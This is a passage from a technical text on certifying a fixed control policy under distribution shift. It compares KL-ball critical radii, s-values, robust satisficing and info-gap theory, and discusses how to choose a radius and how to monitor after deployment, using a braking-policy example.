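Suppose the policy in the running example is fast and fails in 5% of episodes, at a cost of 1 per failure. A cautious alternative brakes earlier and has never failed, but it arrives late in 30% of episodes, at a cost of 0.2 per late arrival. On the logged data, the fast policy has the lower average cost, 0.05 compared with 0.06.

| KL radius | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
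|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 0.001 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.073 |
| 0.0207 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.121 |

The curves cross at a radius of about 0.0027. Beyond that, the fast policy has the higher worst-case cost, because its standard deviation of 0.22 is more than twice the cautious policy's 0.09. The fast policy's worst-case cost reaches a budget of 0.10 at a radius of 0.0207, while the cautious policy's reaches it at 0.087.

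The cautious policy's curve can never rise above 0.2, because a KL set only reweights logged outcomes and the log has no failures under this policy. If the cautious policy can fail in the new city, the curve does not account for that risk.

Each radius here is a divergence between distributions of one policy's cost, so the same new city can lie at different distances for the two policies. Suppose that in the new city, failures under the fast policy rise to 7% and late arrivals under the cautious policy rise to 45%. The divergences are then 0.004 and 0.050, and the costs are 0.07 and 0.09. The fast policy has the lower cost even though its critical radius is much smaller.

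### Computing the critical radius

Worst-case cost at radius $r$ is below a budget $B$ exactly when some $\lambda$ makes $(r + \log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lambda\,\text{cost})])/\lambda$ smaller than $B$. Multiplying by $\lambda$ and rearranging gives $r < \lambda B - \log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lambda\,\text{cost})]$. The critical radius is the largest value that the right-hand side can take:

$$r^{*} = \sup_{\lambda > 0}\big\{\lambda B - \log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lambda\,\text{cost})]\big\}.$$

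With the 10% budget, the expression in braces is 0.0181 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.0176 at $\lambda = 1$. Its maximum is 0.0207, near $\lambda = 0.75$. An analyst who stops the search too early gets a value that is too small, which errs on the safe side.

For a quick estimate, the square-root approximation gives

$$r^{*} \approx \frac{(B - \mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}])^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\text{cost})},$$

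half the squared number of standard deviations between the average cost and the budget. In the running example this is 0.0263, about a quarter too high.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, study this quantity, which they call stability. They argue that analysts and engineers can more easily decide how much monetary loss or prediction error to tolerate than how large a divergence to expect. This seems right, because a contract or a regulation can set a 10% limit on failures but not a limit of 0.02 nats on divergence.

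The critical radius is also connected to the theory of large deviations. If the environment doesn't change, the chance that the average cost over $m$ new episodes reaches the budget is at most $e^{-m r^{*}}$. For 200 episodes in the running example, that bound is 1.6%. It covers only random variation in the old city, so it doesn't bound the chance of exceeding the budget in a new one.

#### Restricting what can shift

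Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, also compute a version in which the distribution of only some variables changes and the conditional distribution of everything else given those variables stays fixed. In the formula, the expected cost given those variables replaces the cost.

In the running example, the failure rate is 2.5% by day and 15% at night. If only the share of night driving can change, the overall rate reaches 10% when that share rises from 20% to 60%, a divergence of 0.38 nats, or about 18 times the unrestricted critical radius. A reader can judge "60% of trips at night" without knowing what a nat is. If the weather can change as well, the critical radius falls to 0.27 nats. In the closest environment that reaches the 10% budget, 48% of episodes are at night, and wet nights make up 24% of all episodes instead of 5%.

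If only the weather can change, no critical radius exists. The failure rate is 8% in wet weather and 4% in dry weather, so the policy stays within its budget even if it always rains.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler use such differences to decide which data to collect. In their example, Boston wants to introduce a job programme that has results from New York. If the programme's effect is sensitive to job seekers' age, it makes sense to find out the average age in Boston first and reweight the New York data to match. In the driving example, the company should ask about night driving before rain. But these radii don't measure sensitivity to worn brakes, which change the failure rate in every condition.

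### Estimating it from a log

The usual estimator replaces the expectation in the formula with an average over the log, or an importance-weighted average if a different policy collected the data. Its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}\big(e^{\lambda^{*}\text{cost}}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda^{*}\text{cost}}\big]\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\lambda^{*}$ is the maximising value. With 2,000 unweighted episodes, this is 0.0051, a quarter of the estimate itself. For a two-valued cost, a more direct calculation is to start from the upper bound of 5.8% on the logged failure rate, which gives a 95% lower limit of 0.0134 for the critical radius. With 20,000 episodes the limit rises to 0.018. The lower limit is the figure to report, since an estimate that is too high makes the policy look safer than it is.

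Costs without an upper limit, such as waiting times, can be much harder. Suppose they have an exponential distribution. Once the budget is more than twice the average cost, $\exp(\lambda^{*}\text{cost})$ has infinite variance, and a handful of very long waits determines the estimate. Namkoong and colleagues study a class of distributions with similar tails, in which very high costs become rarer at a rate $\sigma$ and a number $\alpha$ between ½ and 1 limits how far the optimal $\lambda$ can go. For budgets below $2\alpha/\sigma$, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. For higher budgets, it shrinks only like

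$$n^{-\alpha/(\sigma B)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no other estimator does better across the whole class. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a budget of $3.2/\sigma$, the exponent is ¼, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

This assumes that all distributions in the class have the same $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ can vary even slightly, the error can shrink as slowly as $1/\log n$. At that rate, going from a thousand observations to a million only halves the error.

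The estimate is infinite if the budget is higher than every cost in the log. A log without failures therefore gives an infinite critical radius for any failure budget above zero, even if it contains only ten episodes.

#### The s-value and its threshold

Gupta and Rothenhäusler define the s-value as $e^{-r^{*}}$, which puts the critical radius on a scale from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means a very small shift can change the conclusion. They developed it for questions such as whether a treatment effect could fall to zero, but it also applies to whether a cost could reach its budget. The running example has an s-value of 0.98.

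Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, which corresponds to critical radii below 0.51 nats. With a 10% budget, a policy would need a logged failure rate below about one in 4,250 to pass, so nearly every policy a company might realistically consider would fail. Gupta and Rothenhäusler base this threshold on their own experience and say that thresholds should generally depend on the shift one expects between settings. Choosing a threshold for a certificate would therefore still require estimating a shift radius.

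Their example of Anscombe's quartet shows another limit. The quartet is four small artificial datasets with nearly identical regression slopes of 0.5 and identical p-values. The s-values are 0.47, 0.63, 0 and 0, so the slopes in the last two datasets appear perfectly stable. But in the fourth dataset, ten of the eleven points have the same horizontal position, and the slope depends entirely on the remaining one. No reweighting makes the slope zero, because that point is higher than all the others. If there were a second observation at its horizontal position, some reweighting might well make the slope zero.

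### Tests of the ranking

Namkoong and colleagues tested whether systems with a larger critical radius do better after a shift. In a simulated queue, one server handled three types of job, and the cost of each job grew with the square of the time it spent in the system. They compared a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning with first in, first out and with a simple index rule that serves the job with the highest product of marginal delay cost and service rate. The budget was about twice the trained policy's average cost.

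The other test used a US health survey. Three models, trained on 2015 data about people with low incomes, predicted who had visited a doctor in the previous two weeks. Only ten core variables, such as employment and health status, could shift. The budget was about three times the lowest error rate.

| System | Average cost or error | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|
| Queue: trained policy | 1,869 | 0.225 |
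| Queue: index rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Queue: first in, first out | 2,337 | 0.108 |
| Survey: gradient-boosted trees | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Survey: logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |
| Survey: random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |

In both tests, the system with the lowest average cost did not have the largest critical radius. When Namkoong and colleagues changed the queue's arrival and service rates in five ways, the index rule was considerably more robust than the trained policy, although the two critical radii differ by only 5%. In the survey, the boosted trees deteriorated substantially in the years up to 2018, while the other two models remained stable. The trees had relied too much on the number of home visits by health professionals, a variable whose distribution changed a great deal.

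The survey is the more convincing test because nobody designed the shift. But logistic regression and the random forest did about equally well in later years, despite critical radii of 0.97 and 0.71. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that their measure may still be too conservative for such fine comparisons. Because it covers only three models, the test mainly shows that a critical radius can identify a fragile model when average error does not.

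### The insurance-premium rule

A firm that has not yet chosen a policy can use a curve to apply the premium rule of Blanchet and colleagues, described in the section on experts. At each radius, they find the policy with the best worst-case result and plot that result. In terms of cost, the firm decides how far above the lowest logged cost it will let the curve rise, finds the radius where the curve has risen that far, and uses the policy with the lowest worst-case cost at that radius.

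For the fast and cautious policies, the curve follows the fast policy up to a radius of 0.0027 and the cautious policy after that. A firm that accepts a price of 0.02 can accept a worst-case cost of up to 0.07, which the cautious policy reaches at a radius of 0.0058. The rule therefore selects the cautious policy.

If nothing changes, the firm's cost is then 0.06 instead of 0.05, an increase of only half the premium it had budgeted. Blanchet and colleagues note that the actual premium is smaller than the budget because a policy costs less in the old environment than in its worst case. They regard the rule as conservative, but it can give the firm less protection than it wants. A firm that budgets 0.01 gets a radius of 0.001 and keeps the fast policy, although switching would have added exactly 0.01 to its cost in an unchanged environment. A firm that thinks of the premium as the added cost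 if nothing changes should compare the policies' logged costs directly.

Blanchet and colleagues argue that if the shift turns out larger than the chosen radius, the firm would have been much worse off with the policy that was best in the old environment. This is true when each policy is evaluated under its own worst case, but not necessarily in a particular new city, as the one with more late arrivals showed.

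The choice of radius does not change the actual cost of a fixed policy. The fast policy, for example, has a cost of 0.05 in the old city whichever radius the certificate uses. If the accepted increase in certified cost equals the gap between logged cost and budget, the rule returns the critical radius.

### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing, a method from 2023, starts from a target cost $\tau$ instead of a radius. It selects the policy with the smallest $k$ for which

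$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] \le \tau + k\, D(Q, P) \quad \text{for every distribution } Q.$$

The guarantee holds at every distance, but it gets weaker as the distance grows. On a cost curve, $k$ is the slope of the flattest line that starts at $\tau$ on the vertical axis and stays on or above the curve. Most work on the method uses a Wasserstein distance, but the following lines for the running example use KL divergence.

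| Target | Slope $k$ | Bound at a radius of 0.01 | Bound at a radius of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.66 | 8.7% | 59% |
| 7.2% | 1.34 | 8.6% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 10.7% | 24.6% |
| None (the cost curve itself) | | 8.4% | 23.6% |

Each line touches the curve at one radius and lies above it everywhere else. Setting the target equal to the 10% budget is a mistake, because the bound then exceeds the budget as soon as there is any shift. The line with a target of 7.2% reaches 10% at the critical radius of 0.0207, and the line with a target of 6% reaches it at 0.015.

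With a target of 0.07, the fast policy has a slope of 1.47 and the cautious policy has a slope of 0.44, so the method selects the cautious one. If the target is 0.055, the method has to select the fast policy because the cautious one misses that target even in the logged environment.

#### When each method does better

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare satisficing with the usual method of minimising the worst case within a radius. They measure how much more a decision costs after the shift than the best decision for the new environment would have cost, and derive an upper bound on this excess for each method. Apart from terms that both bounds share, and with $L$ for the largest change in cost per unit of Wasserstein distance, the bounds are:

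| Method | Exposure to the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | $L$ times the distance from the new environment to the nearest point of the ambiguity set | The rise in worst-case cost at that radius for the best decision in the old environment |
| Satisficing | $k$ times the distance from the old environment to the new one | The amount by which the target exceeds the lowest logged cost |

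If the analyst knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the radius can be set to that size, so the ambiguity set contains the new environment and the exposure is zero. For satisficing, Li, Mao and colleagues set the target to the non-robust decision's worst-case cost at that radius. The two methods then have nearly equal prices of robustness, but satisficing still has some exposure, so using a radius does better in this comparison.

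They checked this in a simulation of a shop that stocks two products, where being a unit short costs three or five times as much as having a unit left over. Over 500 random directions for each size of shift, the radius method had lower costs overall than satisficing. Satisficing did worse overall than ignoring the shift, and the gap widened as the shift grew.

If the analyst knows the direction but has to guess the size, satisficing can come out ahead. Both methods now use the guess, one for its radius and the other for its target. Satisficing has the smaller exposure if

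$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}} \le 1 - \frac{k}{L}.$$

If $k$ is a quarter of $L$, for example, the guess must be at most three quarters of the true distance. Apart from estimation error, the price of robustness is also no higher for satisficing, because satisficing is designed for the expected direction rather than the worst one.

In the simulated shop, satisficing could do better than the radius method when the guess was far too low and demand rose mainly for the product with the costlier shortages. The radius method did better when the guess was too high. When demand rose mainly for the other product, satisficing got worse quickly as the guess increased.

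A larger simulation had ten stores that ordered stock in advance and paid 30 per unit for emergency orders. When advance orders were cheap, satisficing had a lower total cost than the radius method if the guess was far too low, and the radius method ordered far too much if the guess was too high. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, satisficing was more expensive than the radius method if the guess was too high.

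These results are about choosing decisions, and partly about upper bounds rather than actual costs. They are hard to apply in advance, because an analyst who knew that a guess was far too low would raise it. Li, Mao and colleagues say that their rules for setting the two parameters may not be best in practice, and that a decision-maker may not have the information the rules require. For certifying a fixed policy, satisficing adds little to the cost curve, because its line is never below the curve.

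### The dispute over info-gap theory

The critical radius also appears outside statistics, in Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory, which engineers, economists and conservation biologists have used. The theory starts with a best estimate and surrounds it with nested sets that grow without limit. A decision's robustness is the size of the largest set over which the outcome is still acceptable, which is the same as the critical radius apart from the choice of sets. The theory recommends the decision with the greatest robustness.

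The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory since 2006. His main objection is that Ben-Haim intends it for severe uncertainty, where the best estimate may be a wild guess, but the analysis covers only values near that estimate. In *Fooled by local robustness*, Sniedovich calls such models "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty with a vast range of possibilities. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010), he concludes that the theory cannot, even in principle, address the difficulties it is meant to solve.

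*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) compares two decisions, one acceptable over most of the possible values and the other unacceptable over most of them. Info-gap theory ranks the second as more robust because its first failure is further from the estimate.

The same can happen with temperatures. Suppose the best estimate for the new city is 15°C. One braking policy exceeds its budget only between −1°C and 3°C, where wet roads freeze and thaw. Another stays within budget only between 0°C and 30°C. Their critical distances are 12 and 15 degrees, so the second ranks higher, although only the first stays within budget at −20°C and at 40°C.

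Ben-Haim replies that the theory is useful precisely when the best models and data are highly uncertain, especially when nobody knows how wrong they could be. The estimate may be poor, but it is the best one available, and it helps to know how far off it can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He also argues that robust decisions are sometimes good probabilistic bets, even though the theory uses no probabilities.

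Another defence, which Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), is that ordinary worst-case analysis requires knowing the worst case, while info-gap theory is for situations where it is unknown. Sniedovich answers that the robustness calculation is a special case of Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the decision with the best worst outcome. He appears to be right about the mathematics, but this matters little for a certificate, which has to be true whatever the method is called.

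The objection about distance matters more. However long the log is, the logged environment may be a poor estimate of the one where the policy will run. The policy still stays within budget at every distribution closer than 0.0207. But concluding that the policy with the larger critical radius is more likely to stay within budget requires a further assumption, for example that every environment acceptable under one policy is also acceptable under the other. This assumption fails in the temperature example.

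Reporting the whole curve answers part of the objection, because the curve continues beyond the critical radius. But a KL curve still leaves out conditions that don't appear in the log.

### Is the critical radius large?

Reporting a cost curve postpones the choice of a radius, but someone still has to decide whether 0.0207 is a comfortable margin. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate about smoking and lung cancer. Researchers accepted that smoking was the cause because an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong influence to explain the data. The calculation showed how strong that influence had to be, but researchers needed knowledge of biology to judge it unrealistic.

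For a policy, the comparison must use the estimates from the earlier sections, measured on the same variable. The divergences below all refer to the distribution of failures in the running example.

| Shift | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Worst half of the log | 0.008 |
| Most distant of nine other cities | 0.012 |
| New city with more night driving and more failures at night | 0.017 |
| Worn brakes | 0.021 |
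| Worst fifth of the log | 0.070 |

The critical radius exceeds the first three values and roughly equals the fourth. Its 95% lower limit of 0.0134 exceeds only the first two, so a cautious reader would not assume that the policy will stay within budget in the new city, even though the policy's failure rate there is 9.5%. Blanchet and colleagues estimated a radius of 0.2 from Michigan's cities, about ten times the critical radius, but the two are not comparable because their estimate includes differences in every recorded feature.

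As with the experts' answers, it is safer to write down which shifts the policy has to withstand before anyone computes the curve.

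## What the certificate says when the radius is a guess

With a shift radius of 0.01, the worst-case failure rate in the running example is at most 9.4% after allowing for the log's finite size, so the company can issue a certificate within its 10% budget. A reader might interpret this certificate in three ways. It could be a claim about the log, that the failure rate in the logged city is low. It could be a conditional claim, that the failure rate is at most 9.4% in every city within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the logged one. Or it could be a deployment claim, that the failure rate in the new city will be at most 9.4%.

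Only the deployment claim answers the company's question, because the company will run the policy in the new city. The 2,000 logged episodes support the claim about the log, and the KL formula extends that claim to the conditional one. To make the deployment claim, the company also needs to know how likely the new city is to lie within the radius.

### The chance of exceeding the bound

Let $U$ be the upper bound that the analyst computes from the log, and $\alpha$ the chance that it falls below the true worst-case cost $C(r)$. If $U$ is at least $C(r)$ and the deployment distribution $Q$ lies within the radius, the policy cost cannot exceed $U$. It can exceed $U$ only if the bound is too low or the shift is larger than $r$, so

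$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{cost}] > U\big) \le \alpha + \Pr\big(D(Q,P) > r\big).$$

The most distant of the nine other cities has a divergence of 0.0121. If the next city is exchangeable with these nine, a radius of that size covers it with 90% probability. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound at this radius is 9.8%, and the chance of exceeding it is at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

Lowering $\alpha$ to 1% reduces the total to 11% but raises the bound to 10.2%, which is over budget. A longer log would lower the bound again, but no log can bring the total below 10%, because 10 percentage points of it come from having only nine cities for comparison.

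The 15% is an upper limit, since a shift beyond the radius doesn't always push the cost above the bound. For example, the city with more night driving has a divergence of 0.017, which is beyond the radius, but its failure rate of 9.5% is still below the 9.8% bound. The degradation theorem from the section on single datasets also limits how far the cost can exceed the bound when a shift is only slightly larger than the radius.

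If the radius comes from an engineer's judgement, the second term is the engineer's probability, including any overconfidence. If nobody has attached a probability to the radius, the total is 5% plus an unknown number. A certificate that gives only "95% confidence" is then correct about the log, but many readers will probably take the 95% to apply to the new city.

The 15% limits the chance that a policy both gets a certificate and exceeds its bound. But users only see the policies that pass, and the chance that a certified policy exceeds its bound can be much higher than 15% if few policies pass.

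Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, measured this difference for a related certificate. Their method selects recorded runs of simulated robots as training data and certifies that at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. They repeated the calibration 2,000 times in each setting. The chance of issuing a false certificate was at most 7.8%, within the 10% they allowed. On one task, however, the method issued a certificate in under 1% of the repetitions, and all of those certificates were false.

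The error limit for certified cases is the allowed error divided by the share of cases that get a certificate. If the allowed error is 15% and half of the company's policies pass, the limit is 30%. If only 15% pass, the limit is 100%, so a certificate guarantees nothing about the policy that has it.

### A forecast, a conditional guarantee or an attitude to risk

People who agree on the formula for $C(r)$ can still disagree about what a bound of 9.4% at a radius of 0.01 means. One way to distinguish their interpretations is to ask what each would imply if 12% of episodes in the new city failed.

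| Reading | What has to be true | Would a failure rate of 12% refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The estimate from the log is sound, and the shift is at most 0.01 | Yes |
| Conditional guarantee | The estimate from the log is sound | No, because a rate of 12% means that the shift was larger than 0.01 |
| Attitude to risk | The company wants this much caution | No |

The forecast is that the failure rate will be at most 9.4%, not that it will be about 9.4%. *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (2013) argues that the worst-case distribution is often unrealistic, so a decision that guards against it may do poorly in more likely conditions. For a fixed policy, the bound may therefore be far above the actual cost. Even forecasting a rate of at most 9.4% requires a reason to think that the shift is at most 0.01, and neither the log nor the formula provides one.

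The conditional guarantee needs no such reason. Blanchet and colleagues describe theirs as a value that holds for any new environment within the KL neighbourhood. The same theorem holds at a radius of 0.0001 and at 0.2, and it gives no reason to prefer either. In the running example, where the distance depends only on the failure rate, no failure rate in the new city could refute the guarantee, because a high rate would only show that the city lies outside the neighbourhood.

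The guarantee also depends on the shape of the ambiguity set, so calling a decision "robust" means little unless one also names the set. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a shop that would order 24 units if it trusted its data. The robust order is 44 units with a set based on a version of the chi-squared divergence, and 18 with another common set. Under the chi-squared set, ordering 18 units is less robust than ordering 24.

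The remaining way to read the radius is as a preference. In finance, a coherent risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number that follows four rules. If one cost is never higher than another, its number is no higher. Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to the number, and doubling the cost doubles the number. The number for two costs together is at most the sum of their numbers. The worst-case average over any set of distributions satisfies these rules. It satisfies the fourth because no single distribution can give the combined cost an average above the sum of the two worst-case averages.

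The worst-case cost over a KL ball is therefore a coherent risk measure, whatever the new city is like. It is at least as high as the average cost over the most costly share $e^{-r}$ of episodes, so a radius of 0.69 is at least as cautious as looking only at the worst half of the log. *Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (2022) uses this connection to suggest that a trader could choose the radius to match its risk profile. Blanchet and colleagues similarly call choosing the radius more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure.

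This position is coherent, and Kuhn and colleagues cite findings from psychology and neuroscience that many decision-makers have little tolerance for ambiguity about distributions. But the certificate then describes the company, because the radius, like the portfolio manager's tolerance for loss, reflects a preference and is not an estimate of the shift. A cautious company could keep a radius of 0.01 even after learning that the "new city" is just another district of the old one.

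A firm that risks only its own profit can reasonably choose the radius according to its own tolerance for risk. But if failures harm passengers or patients, the firm's tolerance for risk gives them no reason to accept the certificate.

### Why some knowledge of the shift is necessary

If a bound uses only the log and must hold in every possible deployment environment, it has to be 100%, because one of those environments is a city where every episode ends in failure. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (2021), call learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless" in general. Any useful bound has to rule out some environments for reasons that don't come from the log.

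At the other extreme, an analyst who knows the shift exactly needs no shift radius. For example, when the shift is a change of policy, importance weights correct for it.

Sutter and colleagues are interested in the cases in between, where people know something about the new environment. A hospital may know that the average patient will be between 40 and 45 years old, or a manufacturer may expect a recession to reduce demand by at least some percentage. Their method has two steps:

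1. Among all distributions that agree with this knowledge, find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the logged distribution.
2. Put a KL ball around that distribution to allow for finite data, and compute the worst case.

In the running example, suppose the company knows only that at least 40% of episodes in the new city take place at night. The closest distribution has exactly 40% at night and leaves the day and night failure rates unchanged, so its overall failure rate is 7.5%. As the log grows and the radius shrinks, the bound approaches 7.5%. The actual rate is 9.5%, because failures at night also became more common.

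The method fails here because it treats the closest distribution as the true one. The radius in the second step accounts only for sampling error, so the guarantee doesn't cover any shift beyond what the company already knew. Under the same assumption, Sutter and colleagues also prove that, for long logs, no other method with the same reliability gives a tighter bound.

They also show that any reweighting of the log is the closest distribution given some piece of knowledge. In their construction, however, that knowledge includes how much more likely each outcome is in the new environment than in the old one, which amounts to already knowing the shift. Partial knowledge reduces the remaining uncertainty, but someone still has to decide how large it is.

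### Outcomes that the log lacks

A KL ball excludes any city where a kind of outcome can occur that is impossible in the old city. If the next city is one of these, increasing the radius does not reduce the second term of the probability bound.

Merging all outcomes into success and failure avoids this, since a new kind of accident still counts as a failure, but it also counts a serious injury the same as a minor failure. Suppose instead that an ordinary failure has a cost of 1, an injury has a cost of 50, and the budget is an average cost of 0.10. With no injuries in 2,000 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate in the logged city is 0.15%. Injuries could therefore add up to 0.075 to the logged average of 0.05, which would put the policy over budget even without any shift.

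The logged average leaves room for another 0.05, or one injury in 1,000 episodes. The table gives the number of injury-free episodes the company would need in order to show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is no higher than that.

| Assumption about injuries in the next city | Injury-free episodes needed |
|---|---|
| As common as in the logged city | 3,000 |
| At most twice as common | 6,000 |
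| Any rate within a KL radius of 0.01 | About 180 million |

The last figure is so large because very rare events can become thousands of times more common while adding little to the KL divergence. Giving injuries a separate budget and a limit on how much their rate can rise would be more practical. Engineers would still have to defend that limit, because they cannot learn from a log without injuries how injury rates differ between cities.

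### Choosing the radius after seeing the result

An analyst who has already computed the cost curve can choose a radius that lets the policy pass. In the extreme case, the analyst uses the critical radius, and any policy whose upper limit in the logged city is below budget gets a certificate. The conditional claim is still true, but the radius comes from the budget and the log, so it contains no information about the next city.

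A milder version may be more common. Suppose four methods each give a radius that covers the next city with 90% probability, and the analyst reports the smallest. That radius covers the city only if all four do, so the guaranteed probability falls to 100% − 4 × 10% = 60%. The analyst may have good arguments for the chosen method and never notice that they selected the smallest radius.

Reading several bounds off one curve is a separate problem that arises only when the cost has more than two values. Haroon and Fleming fix a list of candidates before drawing the calibration sample, test them in order, and stop at the first failure. An analyst can address the problem by doing the same with radii, from small to large, and keeping the last one at which the upper bound is within budget. There is then at most a 5% chance that the policy's true worst-case cost at that radius is over budget. This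 procedure does not affect the chance that the shift is larger than the radius.

A search for the radius can be legitimate if the budget doesn't influence the search. Zhou and colleagues, for example, enlarge the radius until coverage on held-out data is high enough, whereas an analyst who wants a certificate stops searching once the bound is within the budget.

The simplest remedy is to fix the radius, or a rule for computing it, before anyone sees the cost curve. For systems that answer only when an answer looks reliable, *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists four things to fix before drawing the data for a certificate: the reliability score, the groups that get separate guarantees, the order in which to test thresholds, and the distribution to which the certificate applies. A cost certificate also needs a fixed policy, distance, set of variables and radius rule.

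Another remedy is to have someone else set the radius, such as a regulator, an insurer or the authorities in the next city. They have less reason to want the policy to pass, although they may prefer a radius so large that no policy could. Agreeing on a rule in advance, such as setting the radius to the largest distance among nine named cities, protects against both kinds of bias. If the company has already seen the curve, it can at least report every radius it tried.

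### What happened outside the calibrated range

Two studies from 2026 show how statistical guarantees can fail when conditions leave the range used for calibration, though neither study uses an ambiguity set.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that handles household objects. The system adds random noise to a proposed action to create several candidates, then picks the best one. A learned model predicts whether that action would exceed a force limit, and the robot refuses to act if the predicted risk is too high. The paper calibrates the refusal threshold at noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, so that at most 5% of executed actions should exceed the limit.

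Under the calibration conditions, the median violation rate was 2.7%, and the rate was at or below 5% on 86% of random splits of the data. At a noise level of 0.25, the median was 8.7%, and only 34% of splits had a rate at or below 5%.

| Noise level | Median share of executed actions that exceed the force limit |
|---|---|
| 0.20, the edge of the calibrated range | 4.4% |
| 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 0.22 | 6.3% |
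| 0.25 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 11.2% |

The violation rate rose gradually, but the median was already above 5% at the first level tested outside the range. The robot also executed more actions, 84% at a noise level of 0.25 compared with 78% under the calibration conditions, so the rise in violations could not be detected from its refusals.

The median stayed below 5% under three other changes, including a new set of tasks. A certificate that had passed those three tests might have looked generally robust. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a slightly wider range than expected in use, which is sensible, but someone has to guess how much wider.

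The 5% guarantee also seems weaker than stated. The calibration formula limits executed violations to 5% of all decisions, while the theorem refers to executed actions only. With 78% of actions executed, 5% of all decisions is 6.4% of executed actions. The experiments are all in simulation.

Priye and colleagues studied a model that sorts customers' requests into categories and answers only when it is expected to be right at least 90% of the time. In one of the two shifts they created, requests outside the model's categories became more common. When these made up 30% of requests, the share of answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact proportions brought it back to 93.5%, but the model then answered only 45.5% of requests.

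In the other, they turned a share of the model's confident correct answers into errors by changing which answers counted as correct. The requests stayed the same, so inspecting them could not reveal the shift. At 5% severity, recalibrating on newly labelled data raised accuracy to 91.3%, and the model answered 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no recalibration produced a certificate.

### Monitoring after deployment

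Once the policy is running, outcomes from the next city can replace assumptions about that city. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked for a shift at 40 points. The monitor detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small conditional shifts can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, while the system keeps giving answers that its old certificate no longer covers.

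The running example has the same difficulty. Suppose the company tests whether the failure rate exceeds 10% and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The table gives the number of episodes it needs for a 90% chance of detecting a rate above 10%, calculated with the usual normal approximation.

| Actual failure rate | Episodes needed | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 100 | 20 |
| 12% | About 2,100 | 250 |

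Monitoring can therefore stop a disaster early, but detecting a modest excess takes as much data as the original log. If the company checks 40 times and divides the 5% among the checks, it needs about 4,400 episodes to detect a rate of 12% with the same probability at any one check. More efficient sequential tests exist, but every test has to wait for failures to happen.

Monitoring and the radius partly compensate for each other, since the radius can allow for small shifts that a monitor misses and the monitor can catch large shifts that the radius leaves out. This works only if someone has the authority to withdraw the policy and a safe alternative is available. After a few thousand episodes, the company can certify the policy from the city's own log and drop the shift radius for as long as the city stays the same. Blanchet and colleagues similarly suggest that a firm could start with a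 robust policy and improve it through online learning.

### Naming the permitted conditions

A certificate can list the conditions under which the policy may run, rather than allow every distribution within some distance. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "deployment contract" with four parts: a distribution of operating conditions, a maximum failure probability, an error level for the certification procedure, and a fallback controller that takes over when the policy does not qualify. The contract was tested on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. For the paper mill, the conditions covered ranges of sensor noise, delay and drift.

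Under the contract's conditions, 4.4% of the policies the procedure approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The share rose to 7.2% when the actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Continued recalibration lowered that last figure to 9.2%.

The advantage of a named condition is that people can often check it. An operator can measure sensor noise before starting the controller, and a car can detect whether it is dark, but nobody can measure the KL divergence of failures before any have happened. If a named condition doesn't hold, the system can switch to the fallback immediately.

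*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) offers a checklist for such conditions. It distinguishes changes in the starting state, what the system observes, how it carries out its chosen actions, how the environment responds, and the reward. The checklist also covers whether the change happens before deployment, during it, or both. In the paper's experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which part changed. None of the studies it reviewed tested a change in observations or in how the system carries out actions, which for a braking policy would include a dirty camera and worn brakes.

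A certificate that lists permitted conditions must also limit how often each occurs. If it permits day and night driving without limiting the share of each, the policy could run only on wet nights, when 24% of episodes fail. If at most 30% of episodes are at night, the failure rate is at most 6.25%, as long as the day and night rates stay the same. Worn brakes would raise both rates without violating the certificate's conditions. A certificate based only on named conditions in effect uses a radius of zero for everything the list omits.

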